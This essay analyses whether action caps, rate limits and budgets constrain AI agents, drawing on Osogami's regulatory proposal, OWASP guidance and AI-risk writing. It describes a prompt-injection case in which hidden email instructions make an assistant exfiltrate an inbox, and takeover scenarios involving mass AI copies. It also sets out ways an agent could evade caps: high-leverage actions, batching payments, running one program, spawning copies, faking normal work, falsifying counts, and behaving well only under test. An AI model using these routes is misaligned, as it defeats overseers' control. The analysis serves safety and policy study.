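# Does limiting the number of an AI agent's actions limit what it can do?

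## What an action cap counts

An AI agent is a language model connected by software to tools that let it take actions, such as running code, searching files, sending messages or paying bills. An action cap limits how many actions an agent may take, either within a period of time or over a whole task. Developers already set caps, mostly to stop runaway programs from wasting money or overloading other systems. In 2019, DeepMind limited how fast AlphaStar, its program for the strategy game StarCraft II, could issue commands, so that it could not beat people by speed alone. Osogami (2025) argues in *AI Agents Should be Regulated Based on the Extent of Their Autonomous Operations* that regulation should limit how many actions an advanced agent may take before a human steps in.

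A cap limits how many actions an agent can take. People disagree about whether it also limits the damage or the good work the agent can do, and the answer depends partly on what counts as an action.

### One step in the log

Anthropic's *Measuring AI agent autonomy in practice* (2026) acknowledges that there is no agreed definition of an agent. For its study of how people use the company's Claude models, it defines an agent as an AI system with tools that let it take actions, such as running code, calling other programs or messaging other agents. The textbook definition, which Osogami repeats, is much wider and includes anything that perceives its surroundings through sensors and acts on them through actuators. By that definition, saying a single word is an action, so a cap on actions would also limit how much an agent could say. Osogami therefore suggests counting only steps with a tangible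 effect on the outside world, such as calls to other programs or interactions with machines and people. This would exclude the model's internal reasoning and the individual tokens (word fragments) in its output.

In practice, an action cap usually counts tool calls. Anthropic describes how these come about in the guide to its Agent SDK, a kit for building agents on the same loop that runs its coding agent, Claude Code. The model reads the request and the history so far, then replies with text, one or more tool calls, or both. The software runs the tools, subject to the developer's permissions, and returns the results to the model, which uses them to choose its next step. The cycle ends when the model replies without calling a tool.

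In Anthropic's example, a user asks a model to fix the failing tests for a piece of code. In the first step, which Anthropic calls a turn, the model runs the tests and learns that three fail. In the second turn it opens two files. In the third it edits one of them and runs the tests again, and all three pass. In the fourth it reports success. The session has four turns and five tool calls. Only the edit changed the code; the other four calls gathered information. A cap of two turns would have stopped the agent after it read the files and before it made the edit.

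The same piece of work therefore counts as one, four or five actions, depending on what the system counts. For the purposes of a cap, an action is whatever the system counts as one step by which an agent affects something outside itself, such as a tool call, message, command or payment. A system that counts tool calls would count a call that opens a file and a call that empties a bank account as one action each.

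A limit on turns also does not cap the number of tool calls. The documentation for TanStack's *maxIterations*, a turn limit in an open-source toolkit for web developers, warns that a single turn can include many tool calls running in parallel, and that developers who want to limit tool calls should use a different mechanism. The meaning of "turn" varies too. In OpenAI's *Running agents*, the documentation for its agent kit, the turn limit applies to passes through the loop, while a guide of the same title on OpenAI's developer site uses "turn" for an entire run, however many passes it takes.

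### Rate limits and action budgets

A rate limit restricts how many actions an agent may take per unit of time, and an action budget how many it may take per task. *Rate Limiting*, a tutorial for Microsoft's agent governance toolkit, has a working example of each.

The budget is a setting called max_tool_calls. With the setting at 3, the first three calls go through and the program blocks the fourth and fifth. For the rate limit, Microsoft uses a "token bucket", in which a token is a permit for one action, not a fragment of a word. A bucket might hold three tokens and, when it isn't full, gain one every second. Each action uses one token, and the agent has to wait when the bucket is empty.

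A budget limits the total number of actions an agent can take, while a rate limit lets the total keep growing with time. A bucket that holds *B* coins and gains *r* coins a second allows at most *B* + *rt* actions in *t* seconds. Microsoft's sample bucket, with *B* = 3 and *r* = 1, would allow 3,603 actions in an hour and more than 86,000 in a day, while the sample budget allows three however long the agent waits. A rate limit can still slow a harmful process enough for a person or a monitoring program to notice it.

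Even a budget limits an agent only until its counter resets. LangChain, which makes a framework for building agents, offers two versions of its tool-call limit. One counts calls since the last human message, so the agent gets a new allowance each time a person writes to it. The other counts every call in the conversation, across runs. The turn limit in Anthropic's SDK can reset in a similar way. If a new message is waiting when the agent reaches the limit, the software then processes that message and restarts the turn count, but it doesn't reset the total money spent.

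Microsoft's toolkit does not enforce max_tool_calls. The developer must write the code that reads the number from a policy file, keeps count and stops the agent. Microsoft's own sample code adds one to the count for each task on a list, regardless of what the agent does during that task. A developer who copied the sample unchanged could end up with a setting called max_tool_calls that limits tasks instead.

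### What developers built the caps for

In Microsoft's examples, an agent without a limit calls a search service 10,000 times in a loop, runs up a bill, or sends a database more queries than it can handle. The company recommends using both kinds of limit together, with max_tool_calls as a "safety net". OpenAI's turn limit is for agents that fail to finish. When a run exceeds the limit, the software raises an error, which the developer can replace with a message asking the user to narrow the request. LangChain lists safety among the uses of a related limit on calls to the model, along with cost control, testing and company policy on usage, but the danger it describes is an infinite loop.

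Companies that sell access to models also limit requests to the model itself. Anthropic's *Rate limits* covers requests and tokens per minute, and OpenAI's *Rate limits* covers much the same quantities per minute and per day. Both companies cite misuse, fair sharing among customers and the load on their machines as reasons, and Anthropic adds unintended overspending. OpenAI describes misuse as a flood of requests from someone who wants to overload the service.

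These limits count requests to the model, not the agent's actions, and one reply from the model may ask for several tool calls, which often run on the customer's own computers. The limits are also loose. On its standard tiers, Anthropic allows between 4,000 and 13,000 requests a minute for its model Claude Opus 5.5, and 4,000 a minute comes to 5.76 million a day. A single request can also hold several tasks, and OpenAI advises customers who hit the request limit with tokens to spare to combine tasks in this way.

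Spending limits can be misread in a similar way. Anthropic's SDK lets a developer set a maximum in dollars, but this limits only the cost of running the model. An agent with a $5 limit and access to a company's bank account could still pay a $50,000 invoice.

People designed these caps to prevent runaway loops, floods of requests and large bills. Limiting the number of actions works well against those problems because the harm comes from repetition, but it may not work against an agent that chooses each action carefully.

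### One agent or all its copies

If a company gives an agent ten actions a day and runs fifty copies of it, the copies can take 500 actions a day in total. A cap can apply to each agent separately or to all its copies together, and existing software includes both kinds. LangChain's limits apply to a single run or conversation. The limits on requests to a model apply to a whole organisation, so all its agents share one allowance. Anthropic's dollar limit falls in between, because it covers an agent and its subagents, the helpers it starts to do part of the work.

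For agents that cooperate, Osogami proposes recording all their actions in one graph, which shows how one agent's work depends on another's, and limiting the size of that graph. A central controller could keep count, but agents without one would have to report their actions to one another. Osogami admits to having no solution for agents that work towards the same result by chance.

The company that supplies the model may not be able to count the actions an agent takes on each task. Anthropic's researchers could examine individual tool calls from customers who build their own agents, but they had no reliable way to link separate requests into one session. For now, the business that builds or runs such an agent has to set any per-task cap, because it can know where a task begins and ends.

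### An office agent with ten actions a day

Suppose a small company has an agent that handles paperwork. The agent can read files, send email and make payments, and each use of a tool counts as one action. The company cuts the agent's allowance from 200 actions a day to 10. This is strictly a rate limit with a one-day window, since the agent still has 300 actions over thirty days. But for a job that has to be finished today, it works as a budget of ten actions.

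First, the cut from 200 actions a day to ten reduces how much work the agent can do. Suppose an ordinary bill takes three actions, which are opening the invoice, paying it and writing to the supplier. With 200 actions the agent could settle 66 bills a day, and with ten it can settle three. It can no longer send separate emails to 200 customers in a day, and a bug that makes it repeat the same wrong payment can now produce at most ten of those payments a day instead of up to 200.

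The cut does not stop the agent from paying the account's whole balance to the wrong supplier or emailing the customer list to a stranger, because either mistake may take only one action. Leverage is the amount of change that one counted action causes. If the 66 bills averaged $150, the agent used to pay out $9,900 a day, and three payments of $3,300 would move the same sum under the new cap. To hold leverage down, the company would need a size limit, which restricts how much any one action may do, such as a maximum payment.

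Some actions are also irreversible, meaning that their effects can't be undone, or only with great difficulty. Anthropic's researchers sampled 998,481 tool calls and found that 0.8 percent appeared irreversible, such as sending an email to a customer. Claude classified the calls, and nearly half came from software engineering, so an agent that writes to customers all day probably has a higher share. At 0.8 percent, a day of 200 actions would contain 1.6 irreversible ones on average, and a day of ten would contain 0.08, or about one every twelve or thirteen days. That would be a large gain in safety if the agent kept choosing the same mix of actions after the cut, but an agent whose goal is to send one particular email can send it first.

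The cut also gives the agent fewer chances to learn from feedback. Feedback is what an agent learns from the results of its own earlier actions, such as a bank's error message or a supplier's reply. If the office agent takes its actions one after another, an earlier result can shape its next action 199 times when it has 200 actions, and nine times when it has ten. Some feedback arrives as soon as the agent acts, as the error message does, but the agent has to use another action to open the supplier's reply.

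Several uses of feedback require spare actions. Adaptation means changing later actions in response to feedback or changed circumstances, as when the agent holds back a payment because the supplier has sent a corrected invoice. Error correction means acting again to bring a situation back towards the goal after it has drifted or an action has failed, as when the agent pays into a closed account, finds out, and sends the money again to the right one. Trial and error means acting to find out which actions work, as when the agent writes to three addresses to see which one the supplier answers. An agent can instead follow an advance plan, which it fixes before it sees any results. Control theorists call such a plan open-loop. The office agent would decide on all ten actions in the morning and carry them out whatever came back, so its results would depend on how well it had predicted the day's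 events.

An action cap limits how many actions an agent can take, but the outcome also depends on what each action does and what the agent can learn between actions. Critics of caps expect a capable planner with ten actions to pick the ten that matter most, and one decisive email or transfer may be enough. Defenders answer that such an agent must get nearly everything right the first time, in a world it cannot fully predict and has few chances to test. Osogami, who wants caps, concedes that the length of an action sequence is "not a direct proxy for risk", although longer sequences generally widen the range of outcomes an agent can reach, including dangerous ones.

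## The case for limiting how many actions an agent takes

Takayuki Osogami, a researcher at IBM in Tokyo, makes the fullest published case for action caps. He is concerned with existential risk, meaning human extinction or an irreversible global catastrophe, and he sees a gap in existing rules. The European Union's AI Act presumes that a general-purpose model has high-impact capabilities if its training took more than 10²⁵ arithmetic operations. But newer agents get much of their skill from the computation they do after training, as they search and plan, so a model below the threshold could still power a dangerous agent. Osogami doubts that counting this later computation would work, because agents can store and reuse results, share them with one another, or keep learning as they go. He proposes regulating actions instead, because an agent affects the world through its actions however it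 reaches its decisions.

### From single actions to sequences

Osogami proposes that the developer first remove dangerous actions, such as launching a nuclear weapon, from the action space, which is the list of everything the agent can do. The remaining actions should be ones that people consider acceptable individually and in normal conditions, such as writing a document, searching the web or calling another program.

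Individually acceptable actions can add up to something dangerous, because each one changes the situation in which the agent takes the next. In the office from the previous section, updating a supplier's bank details and paying that supplier's invoice are both routine. But if the new details came from a fraudster, the payment goes to the fraudster.

Researchers usually study this problem with a Markov decision process, a model in which the current state of the world and the agent's action determine the probability of each possible next state. They label some states, or some actions in some states, as unsafe. This is practical in a small simulated world, but in the real world an agent sees only a fraction of the state, and nobody knows which features would reveal that a global catastrophe was close. Actions are much easier to observe, since the developer wrote the list of possible actions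 and the agent can record each one it takes.

Osogami therefore leaves the state out and judges only the sequence of actions. A sequence passes only if it would be acceptable from any starting point that normally occurs without the agent. He argues that the starting point may matter little in practice, because some processes, called ergodic, settle into the same long-run pattern wherever they begin. But he admits that real environments are rarely ergodic. Irreversible actions are a clear exception, since the world doesn't return to its old pattern after them.

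Osogami would cap the number of actions an agent can take in a row by itself. If experience shows that all sequences of *T* − 1 actions carry very low existential risk, the cap would be *T*. An agent that hasn't finished after *T* actions can consult a human and continue under that person's close supervision.

### Why one more step should be safe

An appendix to Osogami's paper gives the mathematics. Suppose every sequence has a danger score, which nobody knows exactly, and that a sequence is acceptable if its score is zero or less. Suppose also that the scores of any two sequences differ by no more than the distance between them. (Mathematicians call such a function 1-Lipschitz.) If a sequence scores −1 or lower, any sequence one step away scores at most −1 + 1 = 0, which is still acceptable.

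Osogami's simplest measure of distance is the difference in length. In his example, sequences of up to 1,000 actions are known to be very safe, so agents may take 1,001. If they do so for some time without trouble, regulators can add the longer sequences to the safe set and allow 1,002.

Measuring distance by length alone is a problem because sequences of the same length must then have the same danger score, even if one is harmless and the other is harmful. For example, the distance between ten actions that pay ten bills and ten that empty ten bank accounts is zero. The argument makes more sense if the score describes the worst sequence of each length. The claim is then that the worst thing an agent can do in 1,001 actions is only slightly worse than the worst it can do in 1,000.

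This reading also fits Osogami's concession that length is an imperfect guide to risk, since he claims only that the set of dangerous sequences grows with length. An agent allowed ten actions can do everything it could do with nine, as long as it can stop early, so raising the cap never improves the worst possible outcome. But a regulator can't learn from this how much of the danger is already present with one action.

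The worst case is also hard to establish from experience. An agent with 20 possible actions has about ten trillion possible sequences of ten, and no trial could cover more than a tiny share of them. Osogami warns that advanced agents may recognise a test and behave well during it, or act harmlessly until a date after their release. A record of no harm at *T* − 1 actions is therefore weaker evidence of what agents could do than of what they have chosen to do so far.

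Raising the limit from 1,000 actions to 2,000, one action at a time, would take 83 years if each increase required a month of observation. Osogami's scheme allows governments to choose larger steps, but they would then rely more on the assumption that danger rises gradually. Osogami says he intends the scheme to slow the growth of agents' autonomy.

### What a developer would submit

Osogami suggests that regulators require three things from a company that builds or deploys an agent:

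- a description of the actions the agent may take autonomously;
- the longest sequence it may take before a human must intervene, with an explanation of how the company measures length;
- evidence that shorter sequences are safe, such as past performance, tests and safety evaluations.

A regulator would review these and decide whether the company may deploy the agent. The limits would vary by type of agent, so one that controls physical equipment would have a different action list and cap from one that mainly produces text and images.

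Writing the list makes the developer consider what each tool allows, so it may be useful even if the cap itself does little. Osogami thinks an agent is not ready for deployment if its action space is too open-ended for anyone to check the individual actions. This is a demanding standard, and a coding agent that can run any command it writes would probably fail it.

Osogami suggests that the agent could enforce the limit itself by counting its actions and shutting down when it reaches the limit, perhaps because its objective includes doing so. He concedes that malicious developers could find ways around the rules and would rely on legal penalties to deter them. He leaves open how to make sure that an agent stops.

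### The premise that carries the weight

Osogami states the two assumptions that the argument needs. The first is that a sequence of actions just below the limit leaves the world in a safe condition, which the testing is supposed to confirm. The second is that no single action taken from a safe condition can cause a catastrophe. Together they imply that the next action is also safe.

The argument depends mostly on the assumption that no single action can be catastrophic. If one can, even a cap of one action would allow it. Osogami acknowledges that the assumption fails for some action spaces, and he would prohibit agents that have access to catastrophic single actions.

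He also says that people can easily identify harmful actions and exclude them during development. That is plausible for a missile launch, but less so for writing a document or sending a message, where the harm depends on the content and on who receives it. "Send an email" looks equally harmless on the list whether the email confirms a meeting or persuades an official to do something disastrous. The objection from leverage, that one well-chosen action can do a great deal, applies to this premise.

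The premise also concerns only existential risk. Emailing a company's customer list to a stranger is consistent with the premise, because the leak would not threaten humanity. Osogami's argument therefore can't show that a low cap prevents ordinary losses. For a company worried about such losses, a better reason to limit its agents is that a slower agent gives people more time to notice a problem.

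### Time to notice

Osogami observes that people can often correct mistakes before they escalate because human speed and scale are limited, and that AI agents can work much faster and on a much larger scale. A rate limit removes some of that difference. The benefit is easy to estimate:

expected harm before a human steps in = rate × detection time × average harm per action

Suppose a company takes ten minutes to stop an agent after its first bad action. In that time, an agent that takes one action a minute takes ten actions, and one that takes 100 a minute takes 1,000. If each action costs the company $20 on average, it loses $200 with the slower agent and $20,000 with the faster one. To keep the loss to $200 without slowing the faster agent down, the company would have to stop it within six seconds, which is too quick for most human supervisors.

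Unlike a budget, a rate limit only buys time, and someone has to be watching for that time to be worth anything.

The calculation also assumes that detection time doesn't depend on the rate, which is true when people check on a schedule. A manager who reads the payment log every evening will find a problem that evening at either rate. The assumption is false for an alarm that goes off after 500 payments. At 100 payments a minute the alarm goes off after five minutes, and at one a minute after more than eight hours. The agent has made 500 payments in both cases, so the rate limit has delayed the damage without reducing it.

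Changing the rate of actions may also change the average harm per action. When a bug repeats the same wrong payment, each repetition loses about the same amount, so cutting the rate by a factor of 100 cuts the expected loss by the same factor. But if an agent responds to the cut by choosing actions that do 100 times as much harm, the expected loss stays the same.

OWASP's *LLM06:2025 Excessive Agency* recommends rate limits for the same reason, and with a similar reservation. OWASP is an open-source security community that ranks the ten most critical risks in applications built on language models. "Excessive agency" is its name for the weakness that lets an application take damaging actions when the model's output is mistaken, ambiguous or manipulated. OWASP traces this weakness to tools that can do more than the job requires, permissions that are too broad, and too little human approval,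 and its main remedies are to fix those faults. It lists rate limiting separately, with logging and monitoring, among measures that "will not prevent Excessive Agency" but can limit the damage. Rate limits reduce how many bad actions can happen in a given period, which gives monitoring more chance to catch them before the damage becomes serious.

OWASP's example is an assistant that summarises a person's email but uses a plug-in that can also send messages. An attacker sends an email with hidden instructions, and the assistant searches the inbox for sensitive information and forwards it to the attacker. The owner could prevent this by using a plug-in that only reads mail, giving the assistant read-only access to the account, or approving each message before it goes out. OWASP adds that a rate limit on sending would reduce the damage. If the limit is five messages an hour and the assistant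 forwards the stolen emails one by one, an owner who notices after two hours has lost ten emails instead of the whole inbox. The limit doesn't help if the attacker tells the assistant to paste everything it finds into one message.

Excessive agency rose from sixth place to third in the list's 2026 edition, according to Infosecurity Magazine's *Prompt Injection Remains Biggest LLM Risk, Despite Limited Incidents*. When OWASP (2026) announced that edition, Michael Bargury of Zenity, which supports the project, said the task was to "contain what a fooled agent can reach before it acts". Bargury thus puts restricting what an agent can access ahead of restricting how fast it acts, as OWASP's 2025 advice does.

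OWASP's 2025 advice also applies to Osogami's idea that an agent could count its own actions. It tells developers to check permissions in the systems that receive an agent's requests, and not to let the model decide what is allowed. Those systems should keep the count too, since an agent that an attacker has manipulated may falsify it.

### Speed and numbers

Some writers on AI risk expect the danger to come from systems that act very quickly or in very large numbers, rather than from a single brilliant move. If they are right, limiting the number of actions addresses the source of the danger.

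Andrew Critch, a researcher who has spent years explaining the risk of human extinction from AI, argues from speed in *Slow motion videos as AI risk intuition pumps*. People often ask him how AI could go wrong, think of a way to avoid that particular scenario, and conclude that there is no risk. He now shows them a slow-motion video of people who barely seem to move. He says transistors can switch about 10 million times faster than brain cells can fire, and asks his listeners to imagine a year in which AI systems all over the world decide and act at that speed while humans seem as still as plants.

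Readers of the post objected that 10 million is far too high, and one suggested 100 as more realistic. Others pointed out that thinking faster doesn't speed up physical work by the same amount. A drone that moved 100 times faster would need at least 10,000 times the energy, because the energy of a moving object rises with the square of its speed. An AI that needs people's help must also wait for them to respond, though one reader replied that it could talk to thousands of people at once.

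These objections narrow the argument, but they also show that a rate limit would matter most for messages, trades and computer commands. These have far fewer natural limits on their speed than physical work does, so a cap may be the main thing that slows them down.

However, a cap on actions does not slow an agent's thinking. At Critch's ratio, an AI limited to one action a minute would have the equivalent of 19 years to think between actions. Even at 100 times human speed, it would have the equivalent of an hour and 40 minutes.

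Holden Karnofsky's Cold Takes blog post *AI Could Defeat All Of Us Combined* argues that AI systems that wanted to overpower humanity could do so through their numbers, even if each were only about as capable as a skilled person working remotely. Training such a system would take far more computing power than running it. Using estimates from a report by Ajeya Cotra, Karnofsky calculates that the computers used to train the first one could then run several hundred million copies for about a year each, a number equal to 5 to 10 percent of the world's working-age population. The copies could earn money and rent more computers, which might bring their number into the billions.

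In Karnofsky's scenario, the AI copies gain power through ordinary work. They recruit human allies, trade on financial markets, do research, break into computer systems and acquire property where they can run safely. Most of this takes many actions, so a strict cap on the total would slow it. The cap would have to work while humans still controlled the software that enforced it, because copies that had secured their own servers could remove it.

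A separate cap for each copy would achieve very little. If each copy could take ten actions a day, 300 million copies could take three billion, and an AI that ran short of actions could get more by starting more copies. The cap therefore has to cover all copies together.

A company with fifty office agents can manage a shared cap, but this is much harder for a developer whose model serves millions of unrelated customers, because a total low enough to restrain a hostile group would also stop most of the useful work. The developer could instead apply a shared cap only to copies that are working together, and Osogami's proposal to track how agents' actions depend on one another would help when they cooperate openly. But the copies in Karnofsky's scenario mostly behave well while they wait for an opportunity, and some may fake normal work, so they could look to the developer like millions of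 separate agents, each within its own limit.

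## The case that a capable planner makes each action count

Even a cap that covers every copy of an agent treats a trivial action and a momentous one alike. Critics of caps expect a capable agent to respond by dropping the trivial actions and keeping the momentous ones. Their argument has four premises:

1. The actions open to an agent differ greatly in how much they change.
2. The agent can tell in advance which actions will change the most.
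3. It can carry out those actions, and any steps that prepare for them, without exceeding the cap.
4. The cap does not limit how much the agent thinks before it acts.

If all four are true, a cap mostly removes the actions that matter least. The office agent with ten actions a day would stop sending reminders and filing receipts, but it would still pay the largest invoices and write to the most important customers.

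This four-part version is a reconstruction, drawn mostly from writing about superintelligence (AI far more capable than any human) and from mathematics developed for other purposes.

### Where the premises come from

Eliezer Yudkowsky, who writes about the dangers of advanced AI, illustrates uncapped thinking in his short story *That Alien Message*. In a world where the average IQ is 140, stars begin to brighten and dim, one each second, in a pattern aimed at Earth. After a month and a half, people have received 4,194,304 bits, which they interpret as a picture of objects in a universe with five spatial dimensions. Another picture arrives every ten years. Scientists study each one for the whole decade and work out so much of the other universe's physics that the fifth picture looks almost exactly as they expected.

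The senders are slow and not very bright. Once humans can reply, they persuade the senders to give them internet access. The humans break into computers and pay an unsuspecting helper to mix some vials that come in the mail. The mixture produces tiny machines that build better ones. The escape takes three days for the senders and half a billion years for the humans. The humans represent an AI that thinks much faster than its makers.

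On average, one bit of data can rule out at most half of the remaining possibilities, weighted by their probability. Yudkowsky argues that human scientists fall far short of this limit, and that a superintelligence watching a falling apple through a webcam would be considering general relativity by the third frame. If he is right, an agent could learn a great deal from very few observations, given enough time to think about them.

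The story gives less support to the idea that a few actions are enough. The humans hold long conversations, explore a network, read scientific papers, send messages to laboratories and recruit their helper. Yudkowsky doesn't count these steps, but a budget of ten actions would probably have stopped the escape. The scientists also have to keep correcting their theories as new data arrives. The second picture rules out one of their two leading theories, and the third forces a major change to the other.

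Writers on AI risk also use the term "pivotal act" for a single achievement that would change the course of the world, such as preventing anyone else from building a dangerous AI. An AI might need thousands of emails, purchases and commands to carry out that one act, so the concept isn't evidence that a single counted action could have such a large effect.

In *Superintelligence*, Nick Bostrom observes that a comparatively small increase in brain size and complexity gave humans a very large gain in physical power. He compares the gap between a superintelligence and a human to the gap between a human and a mouse. If intelligence increases power that readily, a superintelligence should be very good at finding actions with large effects.

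A critic quoted in *Superintelligence 8*, an online reading-group page about the book, replies that the much larger growth in brains before humans appeared had no such effect. The critic asks what would follow if a supercomputer were to a human what an elephant is to a mouse. Elephants have far bigger brains than mice, but they don't run the lives of mice. Bostrom's comparison therefore can't establish by itself that a superintelligence would be good at picking actions, though the objection doesn't show that it would be bad at it.

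### Choosing the actions with the largest effects

If an agent can take only some of its actions, the share of their total effect it keeps by choosing well depends on how unequal the effects are. Suppose the effects follow a Pareto distribution, which economists often use to describe wealth. The fraction of actions with an effect greater than *x* is then (*m*/*x*)^α, where *m* is the smallest effect and α is the tail index. When α is lower, a few actions account for more of the total effect. The average effect is finite only if α is greater than 1.

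Under this distribution, the actions with effects above *x* hold a share (*m*/*x*)^(α − 1) of the total. If *p* is the fraction of actions above *x*, the share becomes:

share of the total effect kept = *p*^(1 − 1/α)

The table gives the result for an agent that keeps the best 1 percent of its actions, and for the office agent that keeps the best ten of 200.

| How unequal the effects are | Best 1 percent kept | Best ten of 200 kept |
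|---|---|---|
| All equal | 1% | 5% |
| α = 3 | 4.6% | 14% |
| α = 2 | 10% | 22% |
| α = 1.16 | 53% | 66% |

An α of 1.16 corresponds to the rule that 20 percent of causes produce 80 percent of effects. If the office agent's actions were that unequal, the company would remove 95 percent of the actions but only a third of the effect. At α = 3, it would remove 86 percent of the effect, and critics would have a much weaker case. These percentages describe a very large pool of actions. On a day with only 200, the true share could be quite different, because one action might have more effect than all the others combined.

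The same arithmetic shows how much selection weakens a rate limit. Suppose a company cuts the rate by a factor of 100 and the agent keeps only the most harmful 1 percent of its actions. At α = 1.16, the average harm per action rises 53 times, so the expected harm before a human steps in falls by only 47 percent. At α = 2, the average rises ten times and the expected harm falls by 90 percent. The cap still helps in both cases, but without selection it would cut expected harm by 99 percent.

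All of this depends on the agent ranking its actions correctly. An agent that picked 1 percent of its actions at random would keep 1 percent of the total on average, whatever the value of α. If half of its picks came from the true top 1 percent and the other half were random, it would keep about 27 percent at α = 1.16 and 5.5 percent at α = 2. Ranking payments by size is easy because the amount is on the invoice. Ranking emails is harder because their effects depend on how people respond, and how well current agents can predict those effects is an empirical question.

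The formula also works only when the effects of separate actions add together. If a job requires forty steps and the cap allows ten, the ten best steps achieve nothing. In other jobs the extra steps add very little, as when an agent sends a customer a fifth copy of the same reminder. The cap then reduces what the agent achieves by even less than the formula predicts.

A low cap on actions usually reduces the total an agent gets done, which matters to a company that wants its bills paid. But someone who fears a catastrophe may care more about the single most harmful action available to the agent. If that action needs no preparation, any cap of one or more still allows it.

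### Making each action larger

An agent can also combine several small actions into a large one. It has the same incentive to do this as a business that pays a fixed charge for each delivery, transfer or trade.

Suppose a company owes one supplier *D* dollars more each day, and that each payment costs a fixed amount *F* whatever its size. Each dollar that the company leaves unpaid for a day costs it *h*. If it makes *n* evenly spaced payments a day, the debt climbs from zero to *D*/*n* between payments and averages *D*/(2*n*). The daily cost is therefore:

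*Fn* + *hD*/(2*n*)

This is lowest when each payment equals √(2*FD*/*h*). If the fixed charge quadruples, the company should make half as many payments, each twice as large, so it pays out the same amount per day as before.

An action cap works like a fixed charge per payment, because a payment of any size uses one action. If the office agent replaces 66 payments of $150 with three of $3,300, the only loss is from delay, since the average unpaid debt rises from $75 to $1,650. If the charge were instead proportional to the amount paid, splitting a payment would cost nothing extra, so the agent would have no reason to combine small payments into large ones.

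An agent can easily combine payments that all go to one supplier. With 66 suppliers, it can't merge the bills into three payments unless the bank accepts a single file of instructions for many transfers. Some work can't be combined at all, such as 66 separate conversations with customers. A limit on payment size would also block the larger, combined payments.

### Waiting until an action is needed

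Timing can also make up for having fewer actions. Suppose the office agent has to keep the company's bank balance near a target by transferring money to and from a savings account. Receipts and bills push the balance up and down at random. The balance is typically $100 away from the target an hour after a transfer and $200 away after four hours, because random drift grows with the square root of time.

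The agent could make a transfer every four hours and bring the balance back to the target each time. If σ² is the variance that builds up in an hour and *h* is now the number of hours between transfers, the squared error grows from zero to σ²*h* and averages σ²*h*/2. With these numbers, the typical error is $141. (This is the square root of the average squared error.)

Alternatively, the agent could watch the balance and make a transfer only when it is *d* dollars above or below the target. The average wait is *d*²/σ² hours, so a threshold of $200 also produces one transfer every four hours on average. But the balance spends most of its time near the target, and the average squared error is *d*²/6, which equals σ²*h*/6, so the typical error falls to $82.

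Waiting until a transfer is needed therefore cuts the variance to a third with the same average number of actions. To match that on a fixed schedule, the agent would need three times as many.

This only works if checking the balance doesn't count as an action. Otherwise the agent uses up its limit by watching. The timing of the transfers is also unpredictable, so an agent that needs ten a day on average will sometimes need fifteen, and a strict daily cap will stop it on the days when the balance is moving most. The gain also depends on feedback, so an agent that plans its transfers in advance and never checks the balance doesn't get it. Good timing is therefore an argument against caps on outward actions, but a cap that restricts observations makes good timing harder.

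### Putting more into one action

A single action can also carry far more instructions than a count of one suggests. An agent with 20 possible actions can choose among about 10^13 sequences of ten actions. With a single 200-word email, it could choose among 10^200 different messages, even if only ten words would make sense at each point.

Most of the emails an agent could write would lead to the same reply or to none, and some recipients can only approve or refuse a request. Having more emails to choose from therefore doesn't automatically give an agent more effect on what happens. It helps an agent that can predict which wording will get a busy manager to approve a request that they wouldn't approve if it were worded differently.

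An agent can get around a limit on actions more directly by writing code, which doesn't require persuading anyone. Suppose the office agent has a tool that runs programs. It could write a program that reads all 66 invoices, pays them and emails the suppliers, then start it with a single tool call. A system that counts tool calls would record one action, while a bank that counts payments would record 66.

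Actions that people take on an agent's instructions are harder to count. If the agent emails a bookkeeper a list of 66 bills and asks her to pay them, the bank can't tell that her payments began with one message from an agent. But the agent depends on her cooperation, and she may refuse, make mistakes or ask her manager whether the request is genuine.

### Preparing for the action that matters

An important action is useful to a capped agent only if the agent can reach it before its actions run out. The office agent can settle three bills with its ten actions. If the sizes of the 66 bills followed a Pareto distribution with α = 1.16, paying the three largest would still cover about 65 percent of the money owed. Preparation hardly changes this result because large and small bills need the same number of steps.

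Many organisations deliberately make larger decisions take more steps. For example, a company might require two quotes, a purchase order and approval from two managers for any payment above $10,000. An agent limited to ten actions might use eight of them on one such payment. An attacker may also need many steps before doing the most damage, such as finding a password, getting into an account and learning how the company authorises payments. If more powerful actions take more preparation, a cap prevents some of the most powerful ones as well as trivial ones.

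The agent also has to find out which actions matter. If opening a file counts, it can't open 66 invoices to find the largest three. A single search that lists invoices by amount would find them, but many questions can't be answered with one search.

The choice of what to count therefore affects the critics' argument. Osogami would count only steps with a tangible effect on the outside world, which could let an agent read without limit before choosing its targets. Counting every file the agent opens would make careful selection harder, but would also make an honest agent more likely to pay a bill without checking it.

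A budget restricts preparation more than a rate limit does. Under a limit of ten actions a day, the agent can prepare for 29 days and act on the thirtieth. With a budget of ten actions for the whole task, it has to fit both the preparation and the act into those ten.

### Thinking between actions

The premise that thinking is uncapped is true of most action caps, but a developer can limit thinking separately. Companies that sell access to models generally charge for the text a model generates while reasoning, so a limit on spending also restricts how long the model can think.

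More thinking is most useful when the agent already has the information it needs. An agent with a full set of accounts could spend hours working out which three payments would do most to keep the company in business. But if it has three addresses for a supplier and no evidence about which one the supplier reads, it can't work that out by thinking for another hour. Yudkowsky also concedes in *That Alien Message* that an observer can't learn anything about a quantity from data that isn't correlated with it.

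### When a tight limit makes an agent bolder

A limit can also change how much risk an agent accepts. Jarne Ornia, Bishop and colleagues (2025) study this with a mathematical model in *Emergent Risk Awareness in Rational Agents under Resource Constraints*. Their "budget" is a store of something like money, which grows with the agent's rewards and shrinks with its losses. If it reaches zero, the agent must stop. The number of steps left, called the horizon, is a separate quantity and is closer to an action budget.

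An agent with a store of *b* can't lose more than *b*, because everything stops when the store is empty and any further loss falls on someone else. If *R* is the reward from an action, its value to the agent is:

expected value of max(−*b*, *R*) + expected value of the steps after it, if the agent is still running

When *b* is small, the agent ignores most of a large loss, so it overvalues risky actions. But if it runs out of money, it also forfeits everything it could have earned in later steps. It has more to lose when many steps remain, so it plays safe then and may gamble when few are left.

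One of the paper's examples is a game with two coins. The player starts with $1. The silver coin always pays $1, while the golden coin wins or loses $10 with equal probability. A player who runs out of money has to stop but owes nothing. With one round left, the golden coin gives an average final total of $5.50, against $2 for the silver one. With three rounds left, starting with gold averages about $6.88, and starting with silver averages $6.50. With ten rounds left, silver is the better start, because ten silver flips guarantee a total of $11, while starting with gold has an even chance of ending the game on the first flip. If the player had to pay its debts, the golden coin would never be worth choosing, because its average payoff is zero.

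Another example is closer to an office agent. An AI assistant can ask a user for more detail, give a moderate answer or give an extremely detailed one. Asking for more detail always adds one point of satisfaction. The moderate answer has a 90 percent chance of adding ten points and a 10 percent chance of losing 20, for an average gain of seven. The detailed answer has a 95 percent chance of adding ten and a 5 percent chance of losing 100, for an average gain of 4.5. The moderate answer is best for the user. But if one round is left and the user's patience is down to ten points, the assistant can lose only ten. The moderate answer is then worth eight points to the assistant and the detailed answer nine, so it gives the detailed answer.

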